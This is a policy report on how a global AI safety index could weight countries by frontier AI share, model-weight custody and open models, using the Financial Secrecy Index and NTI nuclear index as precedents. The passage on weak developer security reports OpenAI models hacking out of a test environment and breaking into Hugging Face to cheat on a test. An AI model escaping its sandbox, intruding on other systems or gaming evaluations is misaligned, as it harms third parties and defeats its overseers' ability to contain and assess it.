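The simplest measure is a count of frontier developers, but the result depends almost entirely on which developers count as frontier. The five with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) all have American owners. If only these five count, the United States has 100 per cent of the world's frontier developers and China has none.

Stanford HAI's list of organisations that released notable models in 2025 gives a very different result. The United States and China each have five companies that released at least three. The American companies are OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5) and Meta (3), and the Chinese companies are Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3) and Z.ai (3). The only other company with at least three is South Korea's LG (4). If one release is enough, China leads with eight companies to the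 United States' six.

The United States leads again when counting models instead of companies. American institutions contributed to 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and Chinese institutions to 30. South Korea had 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works, so it counts some models twice.

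"Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", because Epoch AI includes models for their historical importance or citations as well as their capability. The five South Korean models therefore do not by themselves make South Korea a host of frontier AI. There is little sign that any developer outside the United States and China has comparable resources. Epoch AI's cluster dataset listed two large sites planned for 2028, a French campus with around 500,000 chips to be used by the French developer Mistral and a three-gigawatt data centre in South Korea, but such announcements are a weak guide to what companies eventually build.

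Counting developers is a flawed way to weight countries because it treats OpenAI, which has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as equal to a company with a small fraction of that. But the count does show how many separate organisations could make a bad decision, which total compute does not.

### One data centre, several countries

Even perfect data would not settle which country a chip belongs to. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from their owner, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore. Each of the three governments has some power over what happens with the chips, and anyone building an index has to decide which country gets the weight.

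In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that regulates computing power according to who uses it. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to provide more than a set amount of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau and several other countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, gives the threshold as 12 million units of a technical measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A data centre in Malaysia therefore faces different rules depending on the nationality of the companies involved. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms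 were using. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude chips rented abroad, so they understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

A similar problem arises in the Gulf with American companies. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with several of them. OpenAI is the user of one part, Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI very roughly estimates that its second phase, planned for about 2029, will have 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If those chips had already been running at the end of 2025, on top of the 20 million that existed, the United Arab Emirates would have had 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power by location, slightly more than China. Its share by user would have been zero, because all of that capacity would count as American.

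Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 8 per cent of all the chips sold. Britain has only a marginal share of the world's clusters, so most of those chips must be elsewhere. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google when it ranks organisations. It credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and the United Kingdom with only one, so it evidently treats most of DeepMind's models as American. But many of the people who decide what to train and how to test it work in London, where British regulators can easily reach them.

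Banking statisticians dealt with a similar problem decades ago. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, publishes one set of figures on international lending by the location of the lending office and another by the nationality of the bank. A loan from Deutsche Bank's London office counts as British by location and German by nationality. Economists use the location figures to follow money across borders, and the nationality figures to see which country's banks would lose money if borrowers defaulted. Both sets are correct, but adding them together would count the London office's loans twice.

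*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as chip design and data-centre capacity, and records separately whether a country's companies supply each one and whether the work takes place on its territory. Swiss companies are involved in nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are involved in one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

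A table of AI chips needs columns for owner, location and user, one more than a table of bank loans needs, because who uses the chips also matters. An index builder could then choose the right column for each question.

### Most AI chips do other work

The larger problem with counting chips is that most of them are not used for frontier AI. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-resourced developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that installing a chip takes about three months, which would mean that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation then and that the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If installation takes six months, their share rises to about half.

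The other chips have many uses. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Other chips run smaller models, generate video or run scientific simulations. Two countries with the same number of chips would get the same weight, even if one used them to train frontier models and the other used them to recommend videos.

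A country's share of the world's AI chips may become a better proxy for its share of frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, and if that continues, frontier developers could use most of the world's AI chips within a few years. Even for the chips they use, however, danger may not rise in proportion to computing power.

### How the weights change

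The table sets the measures side by side for two countries with large shares and two whose position depends on attribution.

| Measure | United States | China | United Kingdom | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | part of the other 18% | part of the other 18% |
| Chips its companies own, end of 2025 | at least 77% | just over 5%, or about 9% with smuggled chips | part of the rest | part of the rest |
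| Computing power used by the five best-resourced developers, by parent company | 100% | none of the five | 0% | 0% |
| The same, by the developer's own headquarters | 74% | none of the five | 26% | 0% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | 1% | none listed |
| Companies with three or more notable models, 2025 | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The British figure is the most sensitive. It rises from 0 to 26 per cent if DeepMind counts as British, and could then be anywhere from 18 to 36 per cent because the number of chips DeepMind uses is uncertain. The estimates of computing power by user also have a large gap because they exclude Chinese developers. If Chinese developers used every AI chip in China, including smuggled ones, they would have about 23 per cent of the combined total, and more if the chips they rent abroad were included. The true figure is probably much lower, because Chinese companies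 also use AI chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

In the example of 40 countries, the choice of measure has only a modest effect on the world average. The weighted average is between 40 and 48 for every row of the table, far below the plain average. The range is narrow because the United States and China have similar scores, and the choice would matter more if one of them governed AI far better than the other.

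The way frontier share is measured greatly affects how countries rank by risk contribution. The simplest formula multiplies a country's governance gap by its frontier share. With a governance gap of 30, the United Kingdom would have a risk contribution of 7.8 if its share were 26 per cent, but only 0.3 if its share were 1 per cent.

### Which measure suits which risk

The best measure for each risk gives weight to the countries whose governments can prevent it. For the risk that a developer will lose control of a model or release it without proper tests, those are the countries that can regulate the developer. The closest available measure is the computing power that frontier developers use, assigned to each developer's home country. Two governments can regulate DeepMind, so the figure should be calculated twice, with DeepMind's computing power assigned first to one country and then to the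 other.

Data center location is the better measure for theft, sabotage and seizure, because burglars, soldiers and police need physical access to the building. The host state can also cut the power in an emergency. For these risks, the machines that hold model weights matter more than the total number of chips, so location data is a rough substitute for data on where the weights are held.

Measuring a country's share by who owns the computing power suits the risk that criminals or terrorists will rent it to misuse a model. The cloud company chooses its customers and can cut them off, so the government that regulates it has the most direct influence. The number of developers is more informative than any total about the pressure that competition puts on safety, because five competing companies may take risks that one company with the same chips would not.

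Any single country weight for catastrophic risk is a compromise. Computing power used by frontier developers is the best measure in principle, but the data leave out China, so the world's second-largest host would get no weight. Until that gap is filled, the customs-based shares are the most practical default. They cover both the United States and China, include at least some smuggled chips and come from a source that Epoch AI keeps up to date. They need frequent revision because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly; it roughly tripled in 2025.

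## How should custody of model weights count?

Copying model weights costs little more than the disks to store them, so a country can have a frontier model on its territory even if nobody there has trained one. A country with a tiny share of the world's chips may therefore hold a very dangerous model, and the customs-based shares would give that country almost no weight.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, warns that terrorists with an advanced system's model weights could gain permanent access to all its capabilities. They could also more easily remove its safeguards, such as refusals to help with chemical weapons. Someone who only sends questions to the developer's servers has neither advantage, and the developer can end their access.

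Custody is still worth less than the ability to train. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts model weights, a single digital object, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A thief who takes only the model weights gets one model, which will become outdated, and has to steal again to get its successor.

### How copies spread

Model weights start on the cluster that trained the model. The developer then copies them to the data centres that run the model for users, often in several countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, presumably because distance slows replies.

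Copies also turn up in less obvious places. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep model weights on their laptops. A developer that trains a model on a cluster rented from a cloud company also receives the weights when training ends. The American agency told cloud companies to be wary when such a customer was the US subsidiary of a company from a country not on a list of allies, because the parent company might receive the model.

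Countries can divide up chips, but each country that hosts a model has all of it. This changes the arithmetic of risk. Suppose a developer runs the same model at five sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9 per cent

If one site is poorly secured and its chance is 20 per cent, the total rises to 23 per cent. Most of the risk then comes from that site, even if it has very few of the developer's chips.

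### How well do developers protect their models?

The usual measure of security is a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. The report estimates how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A level 1 system can keep out amateurs, a level 3 system can keep out criminal syndicates and insiders, and a level 5 system can withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers.

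Some of the 38 attacks listed in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, such as bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover, depend heavily on the host state. A developer can encrypt its disks in any country, but it relies on the local police to stop an armed gang and can do very little against the local army.

Very little is public about which security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had tightened its protection of model weights, but its standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights but sets no minimum level. Detailed requirements for level 5 are new, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* dates from 2026.

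There is some public evidence of weak security at AI developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models hacked the company's infrastructure to get out of a test environment, then broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Defences that fail against a model on the inside may also fail against a skilled intruder, although this incident was not a theft of model weights.

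IFP argues that market forces alone won't fix weak security, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A developer whose model is stolen loses money, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Security is therefore a matter for law, and a governance score should count it.

### When the United States regulated storage

In January 2025 the US government treated where a model is stored as a risk in itself. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. The agency saw some risk of theft or diversion even when a vetted company stored the model in an allied country with strong export controls.

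In effect, the rule's restrictions depended on both a company's home country and the country where it would hold the weights. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Norway, could receive model weights without a licence if they met security conditions, almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The agency would normally refuse a licence for most other companies outside the allied countries. OpenAI could therefore have held a copy of a model's weights in the United Arab Emirates, but the agency would probably have refused a licence for the Emirati company G42 to hold the same weights there. The rule did not require a licence to use a model over the internet.

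Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce it on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule formally ended in November 2026, when a new rule removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

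The withdrawal provides little evidence about whether storing weights abroad is dangerous. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Published custody scores could offend countries for the same reason. The rule's threshold of 10^26 operations was also a weakness, because it would have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, judging by what its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that December.

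On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

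This order concerned access, regardless of where the copies were. But it showed that a home state can shut down a model worldwide at a few hours' notice, including in countries whose governments had no say. A host state can cut the power to one building, but this doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

### A custody indicator

An index could record which models are stored in each country, how capable they are, what security the law requires, and who can compel access. Only part of this information is public.

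| Question | Mostly public | Mostly not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are stored in the country? | The regions where cloud companies offer a model | A full list of copies, including backups and internal models |
| How capable are they? | Test results for released models | The abilities of unreleased models |
| What security does the law require? | The text of laws and regulations | The security level each site actually reaches |
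| Who can compel access? | The written powers of courts, police and ministries | Secret orders, and contracts between developers and data centres |

The first two questions measure how much there is to steal, so they belong with frontier share. The third belongs in the governance score, where a country could get 0 points if its law sets no security standard for stored models, 50 if it requires protection against organised crime and insiders (RAND's level 3), and 100 if it requires level 5 with outside inspection.

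The fourth question, whether a government can enter a data centre and order staff to hand over a model, has no good or bad answer. A government with that power can stop a model that is out of control, but it can also seize one for its own army. Scoring the power would either reward states that might abuse it or punish states that have prepared for an emergency. An index should instead describe the power in words, including whether a court has to approve its use.

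The withdrawn American rule exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because thieves have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one. An index could likewise count only closed models that are more capable than the best open model. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this cut-off would rise as open models improve. It would need an exception for specialised models, since a biology model could be mediocre in general and still be the best available tool for making a pathogen.

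Even with perfect information, turning custody into a country weight is hard. Suppose two countries store the same frontier model. The first has 60 per cent of the world's chips and a governance gap of 30, and the second has 2 per cent and a gap of 80. If each gap is multiplied by the country's share of chips, the first country contributes 18 to risk and the second 1.6. If custody is instead scored as yes or no, each gap counts in full, so the contributions are 30 and 80 and the order reverses.

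The yes-or-no version overcorrects because it ignores the number of sites a thief could target. If the first country has 20 sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of theft, its chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. If the second has one site with a 5 per cent chance, the first country poses the greater risk. The comparison depends on the number of sites and the security of each, which companies do not disclose.

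Dividing custody into shares that add up to 100 per cent causes another problem. If two countries store a model, each has a half share. When a third country gets a copy, each share falls to a third, although the first two countries are no safer and there is one more place to guard.

Custody of model weights should not affect a country's weight in the index for now. An index can instead publish a label next to the country's weight, showing whether the country has a confirmed copy of a frontier model, a probable copy, or no sign of one. The United Arab Emirates could be labeled "probable" once OpenAI starts serving users from its site in Abu Dhabi, because serving a model normally requires a copy at the site. A law requiring developers to tell regulators where they store their most capable models, even confidentially, would improve this indicator more than any refinement of the formula.

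### Models without a custodian

Openly released models don't fit this scheme, because no security level applies to a file that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they are public. The files are also valuable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. Users can quickly remove the safeguards from such models, according to research that Uren cites.

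An index could assign the risk to the state whose developer released the model. That state's government was the only one that could easily have prevented the release. Beijing seems to think it has that power, since it is reportedly considering export limits on open models. The state may also benefit from the release. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give away model weights to sell the services around them and make other countries dependent. But the state cannot recall a released model, and if the index counted the release permanently, it would keep raising the state's score long after better models had made the release irrelevant.

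The index could instead assign the risk from an open model to every state, since anyone with suitable hardware can run one. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the city of Rio de Janeiro have all built models on Alibaba's open model Qwen. Each government can police what people do with open models on its own territory. But assigning every country an equal share would raise all their scores by the same amount and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Dividing the risk in proportion to each country's chips would, strangely, assign 72 per cent of the risk from Kimi K3 to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

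The American rule of 2025 left open models out. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now", at a time when it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Hugging Face benefited from an open model when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. The safeguards on closed models got in the way, so it ran an open Chinese model on its own machines. But leaving open models out of an index creates a bad incentive, because a country that stores one closed frontier model could reduce its count to zero by publishing the weights.

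The best solution is to count the decision to release a model separately from the copies that result. The release should count towards the releasing state's score in the year it happens, and only if the new model is more capable than the best earlier open model or adds a specialised danger. After that, the model should count towards a common background figure that belongs to no country. The index also needs a rule for derivatives, because otherwise Rio de Janeiro would count as a frontier developer for modifying an open model. The American rule treated a modified open model as the same model unless the extra training exceeded 25 per cent of the original operations or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. An index could adopt that test.

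## How should a country's share be combined with its governance score?

An index can account for a country's frontier share in at least four ways. It can multiply the share by the country's governance gap, shrink the differences between countries' shares before multiplying, or treat the share as one more category in the score. It can also report how much of the world's frontier activity a given rule covers, instead of scoring countries.

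Four invented countries show how much the method matters. Country A has middling rules and most of the frontier activity. B and C have worse rules and less activity, and D has the worst rules and no frontier activity.

| Country | Frontier share | Governance gap | Gap × share | Gap cubed × cube root of share | 81% gap + 19% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 50 | 36 (84%) | about 112,000 (35%) | 54 |
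| B | 10% | 60 | 6 (14%) | about 100,300 (31%) | 51 |
| C | 1% | 80 | 0.8 (2%) | about 110,300 (34%) | 65 |
| D | 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 73 |

The percentages in brackets are parts of the four-country total. Countries outside the example have the other 17 per cent of the world's frontier activity. Depending on the method, A accounts for most of the risk, is barely ahead of C, or comes third out of four.

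### Multiplying gap by share

The simplest formula is

risk contribution = governance gap × frontier share

Multiplying a country's share by its governance gap assumes that each unit of frontier activity is equally dangerous wherever the rules are equally good, and that danger grows in proportion to the gap. Doubling either the share or the gap doubles the country's contribution. Whether risk grows in proportion to computing power is a separate question.

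One advantage of multiplying is that the contributions can be summed. If A split into two countries with 36 per cent each and the same laws as before, each would contribute 18 and the total would stay the same. When the index covers the whole world, the contributions sum to 100 minus the weighted average governance score, so the ranking is always consistent with the world figure.

The total also exposes false improvements. Suppose A drives half of its frontier activity to D. A's contribution falls from 36 to 18, but D's rises from 0 to 32.4. The four-country total rises from 42.8 to 57.2 because the same activity now takes place under worse rules.

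The drawback is that governance hardly affects the ranking, which is close to a ranking by frontier share. If C abolished all its rules, its contribution would rise only from 0.8 to 1. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the largest governance gap is about 3.5 times the smallest, whereas A's share is 72 times C's, and many real countries have shares far below 1 per cent.

### The Financial Secrecy Index

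The closest working precedent is the Financial Secrecy Index, which the Tax Justice Network, an advocacy group, has published since 2009. It now ranks 141 countries and territories by how much they help people elsewhere hide money.

Older lists of tax havens had much the same flaw as an unweighted AI index. Tax Justice Network's *About the Index* explains that these blacklists are based only on a country's laws, not on how much business takes place under them. *The Financial Secrecy Index* (Cobham, Janský and Meinzer, 2015) argued that they gave too much weight to small, secretive places with little effect on the world. When the index took scale into account, the United States ranked sixth and Germany eighth, behind familiar tax havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands.

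The Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) describes the index's two components, a secrecy score and a global scale weight. The secrecy score runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of 20 indicators, such as banking secrecy and whether company owners have to register. A higher score is worse, so it works like a governance gap. The global scale weight is the country's share of global financial services exports, based mostly on International Monetary Fund (IMF) data. The methodology compares the two with gun laws and gun sales: lax laws create the potential for mass shootings, but the actual risk depends on how many guns people buy under them.

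The index combines the components as follows:

value = secrecy score³ × (global scale weight)^(1/3)

The Financial Secrecy Index then divides each country's value by the sum of all countries' values to get that country's share of the world's financial secrecy. Tax Justice Network's online ranking, *The world's biggest enablers of financial secrecy*, defines the score, scale weight, value and share separately, so readers can see whether a country ranks high because of its laws or because of its size.

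Cubing makes the value very sensitive to the laws. In the 2022 edition, the Tax Justice Network raised Italy's secrecy score from 50 to 55, and Italy's financial services to foreigners grew by 19 per cent. Its value rose by 37 per cent and it moved from 41st place to 21st. Most of that came from the score. A 10 per cent rise in the score adds 33 per cent to the value, whereas 19 per cent more business adds only 6 per cent. (The two together should give 41 per cent, so the unrounded scores probably differed by slightly less.)

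### Three reasons against plain multiplication

The Tax Justice Network gives three reasons for not simply multiplying score by scale. First, scores run from 0 to 100 and scale weights from 0 to 1. Second, the weights are so uneven that scale would determine almost the whole ranking. Third, the weights always add up to 1, while the scores have no fixed total.

Only the unevenness is a problem. Writing the weights as percentages, which puts both components on a range of 0 to 100, multiplies every result by 100 and so doesn't change their order. The missing total doesn't matter either, because the index converts its values to percentages at the end.

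Even the unevenness is a problem only if the index has a purpose besides measuring contributions. The Tax Justice Network's index is also meant to influence policy, since it measures them "in a way that highlights harmful secrecy regulations". Campaigners want a ranking that changes when a country changes its laws, but with plain multiplication a small country could reform for years and barely move in the ranking.

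The Tax Justice Network's more substantial argument is that very secretive countries do more harm than their own volume of business suggests, because they set off a "race to the bottom" in which other countries relax their rules to compete. Something similar could happen with AI if a country attracted developers by promising not to regulate them. But the Tax Justice Network does not derive the cube from any estimate of this effect, and it describes the choice of formula as "necessarily subjective".

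### What the cube formula assumes about risk

With the cube formula, A, B and C each have about a third of the four-country total. C scores higher than B, which has ten times as much frontier activity, and almost as high as A. A's share is 72 times C's, but taking the cube root reduces that ratio to about 4.2. Cubing the gaps raises the ratio of C's gap to A's from 1.6 to 4.1, which nearly cancels out A's remaining advantage in share.

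The formula strongly favours governance. Cubing every country's value preserves the ranking and turns the formula into the gap to the ninth power times the share. A country with twice another's gap therefore ranks equal to it with only 1/512 as much frontier activity. Under plain multiplication, it would need half as much.

As a description of risk, the cube formula implies that a country's first frontier activity is far more dangerous than the same amount added later. Going from 1 per cent of the world's activity to 8 per cent only doubles the value. That could be roughly right for the theft of model weights, since thieves need only one copy and will look for a badly guarded one. Under the formula, a gap of 80 is also eight times as dangerous as a gap of 40, and there is no evidence that this holds for any kind of AI risk.

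The results also depend on things that have nothing to do with risk, such as where borders are drawn. If A splits into two equal countries with the same laws, each half gets a value of about 88,900, so together they have 59 per cent more than A had. An AI index would get quite different results depending on whether it treated the European Union as one host or 27.

To give Britain's overseas territories and crown dependencies a joint value, the Tax Justice Network adds up their scale weights, but it sees four options for their joint secrecy score: the worst result on each indicator, the worst overall score, a plain average, or an average weighted by scale. If scores were simply multiplied by scale weights, only the weighted average would give the group the same total as adding up its members' separate values.

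The ranking also depends on how strict the questionnaire is. If the index added hard questions that every country failed, and every gap grew by 10 points, the cube formula would put B back ahead of C, by about 159,200 to 157,100, although neither country had changed. The formula is also very sensitive to tiny shares. If D acquired 0.4 per cent of the world's frontier activity, it would move from last place to first.

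### The Cayman Islands and the price of bad data

The cube root does limit the damage from errors in the shares. The Cayman Islands fell from first in the 2020 Financial Secrecy Index to 14th in 2022, according to ICIJ's *US lands top spot as world's biggest enabler of financial secrecy*. The fall followed the release of new data on the financial services that the islands provide to foreigners.

Until then, the Cayman Islands had not reported its exports of financial services in the IMF database that the Tax Justice Network prefers to use for the index. When a country's figures are missing, the Network estimates them from other statistics, for example by multiplying foreigners' investments in the country by a fixed fraction (about 1 per cent in the 2022 edition). This works fairly well for most countries, but enormous sums pass through the Cayman Islands without generating much in fees there.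 The Cayman Compass, a local newspaper, put the investments at $3.37 trillion in June 2021. When reported exports became available, the territory's weight dropped sharply.

Cayman Finance, which represents the local industry, had complained about this before the correction. *A Review of TJN's Financial Secrecy Index* (Morris, 2021), which it published, called the index "heavily biased, poorly constructed". Mondaq's *Flawed Cayman Finance Challenges Credibility of Tax Justice Network's Biannual Financial Secrecy* reports the industry's claim that the 2020 weight was nearly nine times too high, and that this correction alone would have moved the islands down to sixth. Cayman Finance also argued that the right data had been public all along. It had an interest in a better rank, but the Tax Justice Network's later figures confirmed that the weight was much too high.

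A ninefold error in the weight roughly doubles a country's value under the cube formula, but would have made it nine times too high under plain multiplication. This matters for AI because some frontier shares are just as uncertain. Britain's could be 1 or 26 per cent, which changes its risk contribution 26-fold under plain multiplication but only threefold under the cube formula.

However, the cube formula magnifies errors in the governance score. If experts overestimate a gap by 10 per cent, its cube is 33 per cent too high. Compressing the shares therefore suits an index with reliable governance scores and unreliable shares. AI indices have trouble measuring both, as the high American and Chinese scores in the *Global Index for AI Safety* suggest.

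### What the auditors found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which co-wrote the OECD handbook on composite indices, audited the Financial Secrecy Index in 2018. In *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018*, Becker and Saisana (2018) used rank correlation to compare the index's ranking of 112 countries and territories with rankings by each component alone. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They then tried three other formulas.

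| Formula | Correlation with scale | Correlation with secrecy score | Rank of United States | Rank of Germany | Rank of United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score cubed × cube root of scale (published) | 0.69 | −0.05 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Score × scale, both rescaled to 0–10 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1 | 7 | 28 |
| Score × logarithm of scale | 0.25 | 0.39 | 22 | 35 | 2 |
| Average of score and logarithm of scale | 0.28 | 0.37 | 14 | 22 | 2 |

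Even with the secrecy score cubed and the scale weight reduced to its cube root, scale still dominated the published ranking, and the secrecy score had almost no overall relation to it. Most of the countries have tiny scale weights that differ by very large factors. A millionfold difference in scale is still a hundredfold difference after the cube root, while doubling the secrecy score multiplies the value by only eight. The secrecy score did draw attention to a few countries. Kenya came 27th overall because it ranked 9th for secrecy, though only 57th for scale.

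A logarithm compresses the weights much more than a cube root and gives the two components more equal influence. But it cannot be applied directly to AI shares, because many countries have no measurable frontier activity and zero has no logarithm. A small amount could be added to every share, but the ranking would then depend on the size of that amount.

Becker and Saisana advised the Tax Justice Network to plot scale and secrecy on separate axes of a chart instead of combining them with any of the four formulas. Their reason was that the two were negatively correlated (−0.52), since large financial centres tend to be less secretive. They accepted that a single ranking "would undoubtedly seem irresistible to some" and could be useful for advocacy. If the network published one, they suggested also writing reports on the 16 countries and territories that entered the top 30 only under one of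 the other formulas. The Tax Justice Network kept its formula, partly so that results would stay comparable with earlier years.

An AI index could easily run into the same problem. The United States and China have two of the three best scores in the *Global Index for AI Safety* and most of the frontier activity. Their small governance gaps would lower their combined risk scores while their large shares would raise them, so the result would depend mainly on how strongly the formula compressed the shares.

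### Adding scale as a category

An index can also add frontier share to the score instead of multiplying by it:

risk score = (1 − w) × governance gap + w × frontier share

Here w is the indicator weight given to scale. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses a version of this method to rank how well countries protect nuclear material from theft. According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology*, the "Quantities and Sites" category made up 19 per cent of the 2023 score. The other 81 per cent came from security measures, international norms, domestic commitments and the country's general risk environment.

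A higher NTI score is better, so a country loses points for holding more material, keeping it at more sites, moving it more often and increasing its stock. Many governments keep these figures secret, so the index sorts the estimated quantities into eight bands, and small errors rarely change a score. An AI index could band uncertain frontier shares in the same way, although a small error could still change the score of a country near the edge of a band.

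The quantities and sites category greatly lowered the United States' rank in the first edition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2012) gave the country 22 in that category but 100 for security and control measures, the joint best result. Its overall score of 78 tied it with Belgium for 13th place out of 32. It would have come second without its large number of nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). Readers who saw only the rank could have missed the perfect security score and concluded that American nuclear material was poorly guarded.

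Adding the scores for scale and governance assumes that they contribute to risk separately. A large stock worsens a country's score by the same number of points whether its security is excellent or terrible, and bad rules worsen it just as much when there is nothing to guard. This is wrong if risk is hazardous activity multiplied by the chance that something goes wrong. In the four-country example, with a weight of 19 per cent for scale, D gets the worst risk score, 73, although it has no frontier activity. A gets 54, and would overtake D only if scale had a weight of more than about 36 per cent. NTI avoids this result by ranking countries without weapons-usable material separately.

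There is a reasonable argument for giving scale only a modest role in an index of theft. In the foreword to the 2012 report, the former US senator Sam Nunn wrote that terrorists will go where nuclear material is most vulnerable, which isn't necessarily where there is the most of it. The same could be true of people who want to steal model weights. But this argument doesn't apply to the risk that a developer loses control of its own model.

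Statistics can't determine the right weight for scale. NTI's spreadsheet lets users change the weights, and one option is principal components analysis, which gives more weight to indicators that explain more of the variation between countries. That method cuts the weight of "Quantities and Sites" to 3 per cent and gives the quantity of material no weight. NTI warns users not to treat these weights as an alternative to its own, because the calculation doesn't account for what the indicators mean. Plutonium can be made into a bomb, so its quantity matters whether or not it correlates with the other indicators.

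Adding a country's share to its governance score also rewards the country for having a smaller share. NTI wants its nuclear index to encourage countries to hold less weapons-usable material. Ten countries gave up all or most of theirs between 2012 and 2018, although nobody has shown that the index caused it. Few governments would accept having less frontier AI as a goal. A country could also improve its score by driving a developer abroad, and since an additive index has no meaningful world total, the extra risk elsewhere could go unnoticed.

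The category can record the kind of activity as well as the amount. In the 2026 edition of its sabotage ranking, NTI added questions about whether a country reprocesses spent fuel or uses plutonium-based fuels. An AI index could similarly distinguish a country where developers train frontier models from one where they only serve users.

### Measuring the coverage of a rule

An index doesn't have to score countries to take account of frontier share. It can report how much of the world's frontier activity takes place under a particular rule:

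coverage = sum of the frontier shares of all countries where the rule is in force

Economists track carbon pricing this way, by estimating what share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions a carbon tax or trading scheme covers. Suppose that A, C and D require AI developers to report serious incidents, while B, C and D require outside tests of new models. Each rule is in force in three of the four countries, but incident reporting covers 73 per cent of the world's frontier activity and testing covers 11 per cent.

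Coverage is closely related to plain multiplication. If an index consisted of just these two rules with equal indicator weights, A and B would score 50, and C and D would score 100. Weighting those scores by frontier share gives 42, which is also the average of the two coverage figures, 73 and 11. Similarly, the weighted world score of any index that averages yes-or-no questions is an average of coverage figures. Publishing the coverage figures separately gives the same information and also shows which rule is missing and where.

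Coverage figures are also easier to check, because nobody has to judge how many points a testing rule is worth compared with a reporting rule. A critic can dispute only whether the rule exists and how large the shares are. For the same reason, coverage figures can't rank countries, so they are less useful for putting pressure on a particular government.

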